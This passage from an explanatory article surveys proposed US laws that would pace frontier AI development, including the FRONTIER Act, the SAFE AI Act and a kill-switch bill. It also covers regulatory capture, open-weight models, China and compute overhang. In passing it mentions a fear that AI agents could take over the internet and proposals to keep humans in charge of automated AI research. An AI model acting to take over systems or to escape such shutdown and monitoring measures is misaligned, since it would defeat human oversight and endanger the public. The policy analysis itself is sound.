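| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Company needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
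| Power over the pace of development | None reported | None reported | Can require limits on the growth of capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act changed a great deal in five months. Under the version that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, the commerce secretary could restrict a company's work only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text, in *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), applies that term to a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the July bill would also have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the state laws would lose their force at once, while the outside auditors meant to take over would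 need years to set up. Trahan's new version no longer overrides the state laws, but Obernolte is no longer a sponsor.

The word "imminent" matters because officials who had to show that a catastrophe was close could rarely act on a danger whose probability nobody knows, the situation described in premise 2.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses pacing. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, to require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only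 after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December, those measures would not have started until mid-2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears that AI agents could take over the internet.

Lawmakers have also proposed smaller measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a way of shutting their systems down, and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track how well AI can build AI, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, adding a deadline that the September accord lacked.

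### Are the leaders writing rules for themselves?

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they are meant to control. In 2025 David Sacks, then in the White House, accused Anthropic of frightening officials into adopting rules that would benefit it. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

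Rules differ in how much they favor the leading companies. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A waiting period or a capability threshold affects the company with the best model first, which gives its rivals time to catch up. A limit on how much every company may improve in a year would preserve the current order. So the capture objection is strongest against expensive paperwork and uniform growth limits, and weakest against thresholds that only the leaders have reached.

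The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act responded to the worry about small companies. Rep. Obernolte's office said the bill tied its duties to heavy spending on AI research and development, so smaller developers could avoid most of the red tape.

Amodei's proposal for companies to agree limits on their progress also raises an antitrust problem. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products are normally illegal, so he wants governments to help arrange the talks and grant narrow exemptions from antitrust law. An exemption could cover safety standards without letting companies discuss prices or customers. But a company could still use safety as an excuse to delay a product it didn't want to compete on, which would hurt customers, who could hardly tell it was happening. Embedded evaluators who report to the public would make such abuse harder.

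The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture story, because capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and are wary of the industry. His point is fair for Amodei's essays but not for Anthropic's lobbying. In October, a draft bill that the company had been privately showing lawmakers leaked. Under the draft, officials would have to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model, and could do so only if harm on the scale described in the July FRONTIER Act was foreseeable and imminent. No other official could halt a model on their own authority, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*. In June, Amodei had said that governments should be able to block releases. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft, particularly on whether it would override state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that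 federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed.

So regulatory capture may produce weak rules that replace stronger ones, as well as strict rules that keep competitors out, but Sacks's accusation covers only the strict rules.

### Open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the models. Rules that suit a company like Anthropic may be impossible for these developers to follow. They can't withdraw a model that people have already copied, and they can't monitor someone who runs it on a private computer. A rule that requires developers to prove they can monitor any model above a certain threshold amounts to a ban on openly releasing those models. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about leaving powerful AI to a few companies applies to this rule in particular.

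The usual reply is that most open models would fall below the threshold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. But the threshold has to be either fixed or relative to the best models. More open models will exceed a fixed threshold each year as they improve. A relative threshold will always let developers publish models slightly behind the best ones, however dangerous those models have become. Supporters of open models should prefer a relative threshold, and people who worry about biological weapons should prefer a fixed one.

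### Would China comply?

Amodei wants the United States to slow down and also to increase its lead over China through tighter export controls. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. If China's government believes that, it has little reason to sign an agreement.

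Even a signed agreement might be impossible to check. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei offers the later agreements on nuclear missiles as a model for limits on AI self-improvement, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

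The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of a race between two countries, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind uses the time to catch up. In the model, the country behind stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse for itself, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing may do more to bring about a slowdown than export controls. But the controls still affect how long the United States can pause before losing its lead.

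Amodei thinks countries could more easily agree to ban dangerous uses and test models before release than to slow down globally. Short delays by American companies don't need China's agreement, as long as they add up to less than the companies' lead over China.

### A rush when the pause ends

During the 2023 debate on pausing, opponents argued that a pause would only replace gradual progress with a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains this argument, called "compute overhang". Chips would keep improving while companies weren't training new models. When the pause ended, every company could use the better chips at once, and the first new models might be far more capable than any studied before.

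The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, it would be about 1.1 times as large after six weeks, 1.4 times after six months, 4 times after two years, and 32 times after five years. A six-week delay like Anthropic's therefore creates hardly any overhang, but a long pause creates a serious one unless the agreement also limits how many chips companies accumulate.

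Ending the pause gradually would also help. A government could raise the permitted amount of computing power a little each year to give developers time to study each new generation. The objection therefore applies to pauses that end on a fixed date and to long pauses that don't cover chips, but much less to waiting periods and thresholds.

### Too weak, and in the wrong hands

Many critics think pacing doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compares it to easing off the accelerator while heading for a cliff, when the driver should brake. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

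Their argument is strongest against thresholds and tests, which depend on measuring danger correctly. It is weaker against a waiting period, which applies to every new frontier model whether or not it passes its tests. But if people have no way to learn whether a model is safe, they can't use the waiting time well, and the case for stopping altogether becomes much stronger. Amodei thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, while critics such as Westover and Sheffield doubt that regulators could turn those lessons into reliable approvals.

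Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi wants him to explain how Anthropic would recognise this, and to say whether he would want a pause if every country joined. The second question is reasonable, since the worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to a pause that included them and that outsiders could verify.

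Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a practical argument for starting with weak rules. Rigorous methods for managing AI's risks could take decades to develop, so he thinks companies should adopt rough ones, find their faults and keep revising them, as they would the first version of a product. The industry's habit of shipping first suits safety rules better than it suits AI systems, because a clumsy rule is usually easier to repair than a catastrophe. But this approach works only if people tighten the rules over time, and when Anthropic revised its own policy in February, it dropped its promise to pause.

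Other critics object mainly to companies deciding for themselves. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its own use. Thezvi suspects that any company could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Amodei's November essay very good, but noted that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, its own October draft, which contained almost none of the essay's proposals. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, and suggested testing this by having somebody write the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. The SAFE AI Act comes close to that bill, with its government evaluators, power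 to block releases and limits on growth.
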